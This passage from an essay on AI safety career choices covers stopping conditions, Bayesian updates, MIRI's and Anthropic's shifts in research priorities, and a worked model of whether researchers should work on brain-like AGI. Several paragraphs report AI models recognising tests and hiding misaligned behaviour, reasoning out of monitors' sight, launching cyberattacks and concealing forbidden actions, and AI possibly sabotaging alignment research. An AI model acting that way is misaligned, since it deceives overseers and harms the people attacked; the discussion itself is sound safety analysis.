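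*How much career exploration is enough?* suggests the simpler rule of exploring only while it's still changing your mind about which option is best. People who follow this rule may stop too early if the important evidence comes late. But the more common mistake, according to 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration*, is staying too long in something that isn't working. It recommends doing most of your exploring early in your career, when you know least and have the most time to use what you learn.

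After a failed trial, Nora might still spend an afternoon a month keeping up with research on brain-like AGI. She wouldn't produce anything, but she might learn of a discovery that should change her mind. That's worth a few days a year if she would otherwise probably hear of it too late, but not if a colleague would tell her anyway.

### Leaving the work for AI to finish

Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that a long project may be worth starting even for someone who expects advanced AI soon, because AIs capable of research could finish it if people don't. Somebody will have to tell those AIs what to work on, and people can direct them well only towards subjects that people already partly understand. Without the unfinished projects, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. The argument applies mainly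 to work such as agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, since interpretability and AI control may have uses sooner.

This argument differs from Ord's reason for writing a book because it doesn't require anyone to think AI will arrive late. If it's right, a project could be worth starting even if it would take people thirty years and they have only three years left.

In the replies, Nikola Jurkovic points out that someone has to put the AI researchers to work on the subject, and that this may depend on the leaders of AI companies. People working on an unpopular idea should therefore spend much of their time making it credible to others. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thinks company leaders won't matter much, because at least one company will probably keep selling access to its best models and outsiders can direct those models themselves. Lucas Teixeira answers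 that companies will keep most of their computing power for their own research. Thane Ruthenis adds that they may stop selling their most capable models, for instance because the models are too useful for cyberattacks, and that a 90-day delay could be a huge disadvantage if progress speeds up.

Charbel-Raphaël accepts that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but thinks short timelines probably make long-term research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from monitoring today's models and from policy, and a mistaken theory could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. He also suspects motivated reasoning, since people who have invested years in theory want a reason to continue. That's a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Theorists could test their motives by asking whether they'd recommend the same subject to someone who hadn't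 started.

Suppose a long project is worth 10 units if AI arrives late, and a quick project is worth 3 units whenever it arrives. If the long project is worth nothing when AI arrives early, it's the better choice as long as the chance of early arrival is below 70%. If it keeps a tenth of its value, as Charbel-Raphaël suggests, the threshold is where

10 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 3,

or about 78%. So Nesov's argument would change the decision only for people who put early arrival between 70% and 78%. If the long project kept half its value, though, it would beat the quick one at any probability. Nearly everything depends on how much an unfinished project helps.

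The Anthropic experiments described earlier provide a little evidence about that. Giving AI agents different starting points helped on an open problem but not on well-studied failures. This suggests unfinished human work is most useful on poorly understood problems, which fits Nesov's emphasis on theory. But those agents could measure their progress, which is often impossible in theoretical work.

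A commenter called Mis-Understandings concludes that people should leave behind both a way to check an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. For brain-like AGI, that might mean first writing a set of tests that any proposed scoring rule has to pass, then trying to design the rule. Another commenter gives the example of research on ageing, which needs data on processes that take decades. Future AI could analyse such data quickly but couldn't go back and collect it. So anyone who expects AI to take over the research should give priority to work that takes a long time however quickly the thinking is done.

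The most serious objection is that the AIs doing the research may not be trustworthy. A commenter called Haiku lists this objection first, and dismisses the argument as "just cope" that makes people feel better about what they're already doing. AI capable of finishing alignment research might also be capable of sabotaging it. Tests that people can apply themselves offer some protection, but much theoretical work is hard to check. If people can't trust AI to finish a theory, the unfinished version may be worth much less than a tenth of a finished one.

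### Writing down when to stop

It's better to decide at the start what observation would make you stop, because people who wait to see how a project feels after two years can always find a reason to continue. A useful stopping condition includes a date, an observation an outsider could check, the credence you'd then have in the scenario, and what you'd do next.

Suppose a researcher at 10% writes: "On 31 December 2027, have AI agents based on LLMs run a leading company's research for three months without human researchers directing them?" She thinks there's only a 5% chance of this if the first AGI will be brain-like, because in that case LLMs probably can't do it. Otherwise she puts the chance at 50%. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities. If it has happened, her odds become

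(0.10/0.90) × (0.05/0.50) = 1/90, or about 1.1%.

If it hasn't, they become

(0.10/0.90) × (0.95/0.50) ≈ 0.21, or about 17%.

She might add that below 4% she'll take a month to write up her results and then go back to LLM safety, and that otherwise she'll continue until a second check a year later. She should ask a colleague to decide whether the condition has been met, since by then she'll have a stake in the answer.

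Doing the calculation beforehand shows whether the observation is worth waiting for. If she had instead chosen "a new LLM will set a record on some well-known test", she might put that at 99% if LLMs lead to AGI and 95% if they don't. Seeing it would lower her probability of brain-like AGI only from 10% to 9.6%. The record is nearly as likely either way, so she shouldn't change her plans because of it, even if it sounds like bad news for brain-like AGI.

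You can reasonably stay on a project at a lower probability of the scenario than you'd need to join it. Suppose you have three years and would spend the first learning the subject. If you'd join only at 6% or more, then after that first year it makes sense to stay at anything above 4%, because you now have two productive years ahead in either job, whereas at the start you had two in this one and three in the other. This reasoning counts only the work still ahead, so it avoids the sunk-cost mistake of staying because the first year would otherwise have been wasted.

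Some conditions for changing course should concern the work instead of the scenario. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The team tracked how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. This accuracy improved, but nobody knew how high it had to be, and in the first six months the team learned little about whether the technique could do what they had hoped. They learned much more from practical tests, such as whether the features helped to classify unfamiliar kinds of text. The features mostly didn't help, and the team then gave the technique a lower priority.

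It now looks for a "proxy task", a test on today's models whose result would change your mind about whether you're getting closer to your real goal. If it can't find one after exploring, it drops the project. Where the available tests are very poor, it thinks researchers should usually wait for better models. Applied strictly, this would rule out most work on brain-like AGI. Byrnes argues for starting early because making such a system safe may take longer than building it. That is a reason to accept poorer tests, but a researcher who accepts them should expect to take longer to notice mistakes.

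### Two organisations that changed course

MIRI changed direction several times before it turned to policy. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on how to make such AI safe. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan.

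In 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and politicians were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a US Senate forum that year, for example, the majority leader began by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

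MIRI swapped one long shot for another because their relative chances had changed, though it kept some research going. A dissenting staff member thought research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run and wanted it to do technical work that regulators could use. A reader asked whether people hired to do mathematics would be any good at policy. Both objections are about skills, not how likely the plan is to work, and MIRI could have been right about the scenario and still have been the wrong organisation to act on it.

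Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for its current models. In 2025, for example, Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on some of Anthropic's existing tests. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team partly suppressed this ability, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

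Another reason is that people may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including AI systems launching cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to find out why these happened, which often means working out what the model was "thinking".

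A team with the 2024 agenda could have written most of this down as stopping conditions, such as "if a model solves hard problems without showing its reasoning, move half the team to monitoring". Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. It was disappointed with progress towards full understanding, and thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough that it particularly valued work that would pay off by then.

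*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees. It argues that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful explanations of what networks do, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what's really going on. The moves by the two companies don't refute this. If anything, they make ambitious work more neglected, which gives an outsider who thinks it has a reasonable chance of success more reason to do it. An outsider is also less likely to have access to the newest models, which Lindsey's team needs for its current work.

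### Three researchers and one scenario

Ines, Marek and Joyce all work on LLM safety, and all think brain-like AGI is unlikely. Each could join the safety work on it for a year, support that work by spending a tenth of the year helping a specialist, or leave it alone.

They disagree about how crowded the scenario is. Suppose 600 people work on LLM safety and one works on brain-like AGI. If a tenth of the LLM work would carry over, brain-like AGI has the equivalent of 61 people working on it. By the logarithmic formula, a unit of progress there then does about 10 times as much good as a unit on LLMs (600/61). The multiple falls to about 5 if a fifth of the work carries over, and to about 2 if half does.

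This makes the value of staying easy to calculate. If only a tenth of someone's LLM work helps with brain-like AGI but each unit does ten times as much good there, their present work is worth about the same in either scenario. The options are then worth

- join: a × (p × m + (1 − p) × g),
- support: 0.9 × c + p × m × u,
- leave alone: c,

with the letters explained in the table.

| | Ines | Marek | Joyce |
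|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI is brain-like (p) | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of LLM safety work that would carry over | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Good done by a unit of progress on brain-like AGI, compared with LLMs (m) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Units they'd produce on brain-like AGI in a year (a) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of those units that would help if AGI is an LLM (g) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Units of LLM work lost if they left, after allowing for a replacement (c) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
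| Units they'd add by helping a specialist for a tenth of the year (u) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value of joining | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Value of supporting | 5.1 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| Value of leaving it alone | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

For Ines, joining is worth 5 × (0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 7.9, nearly twice as much as staying, so she should work on the scenario. Marek thinks brain-like AGI is more likely than Ines does, but he should only support that work, because he's an excellent engineer who knows no neuroscience. He could save a specialist months of programming, but he'd make a poor specialist and his current team would struggle to replace him. Joyce has the same skills as Ines but should not work on the scenario.

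Changing one input at a time shows what each decision depends on.

| Change | Ines | Marek | Joyce |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Join | Support | Leave alone |
| All three give the scenario 15% | Join | Support | Leave alone |
| Each person's credence halves | Support | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| All three think 10% of LLM work carries over | Join | Support | Join |
| All three think 20% carries over | Support | Support | Support |
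| All three think 50% carries over | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Each would lose twice as much LLM work by leaving | Support | Leave alone | Leave alone |

They could spend a week debating the probability, agree on 15%, and all still do what they would have done anyway. The disagreement between Ines and Joyce is almost entirely about how much LLM safety work would carry over. Given Joyce's view of the carry-over, she would need a credence above 20% for supporting the work to make sense, and above 41% for joining it. They'd do better to take twenty recent results in LLM safety and ask Byrnes and a couple of sceptics which of them would still apply to a brain-like AGI. If a fifth would, Ines should support the work instead of joining, though the scores are then so close (4.4 for supporting, 4.2 for joining and 4.0 for staying) that her preferences could reasonably decide it.

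Given Marek's skills, he'd do more good by helping a specialist than by becoming one, even if he were certain that AGI would be brain-like. His credence affects only whether he should help at all, and the threshold is about 11%. His help also has to be something a specialist needs. If it added less than 0.8 units, he'd do better to spend the whole year on his own job.

Joyce could also look for a brain-like AGI project that nobody else was likely to do and where two-thirds of her work would help with LLMs. Joining it would be worth as much as staying where she is. But a project like that hardly depends on the scenario, and she could justify it to colleagues without mentioning brain-like AGI.

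Ines should write down her stopping condition before she starts. If LLM agents are running a company's research on their own by the end of 2027, the likelihoods given earlier would lower her probability for the scenario from 15% to under 2%. Joining would then be worth about 1.4 units a year, compared with 4 for her old work, so she should return to her old work. Marek's probability would fall from 20% to about 2.4%, and he should stop helping too.
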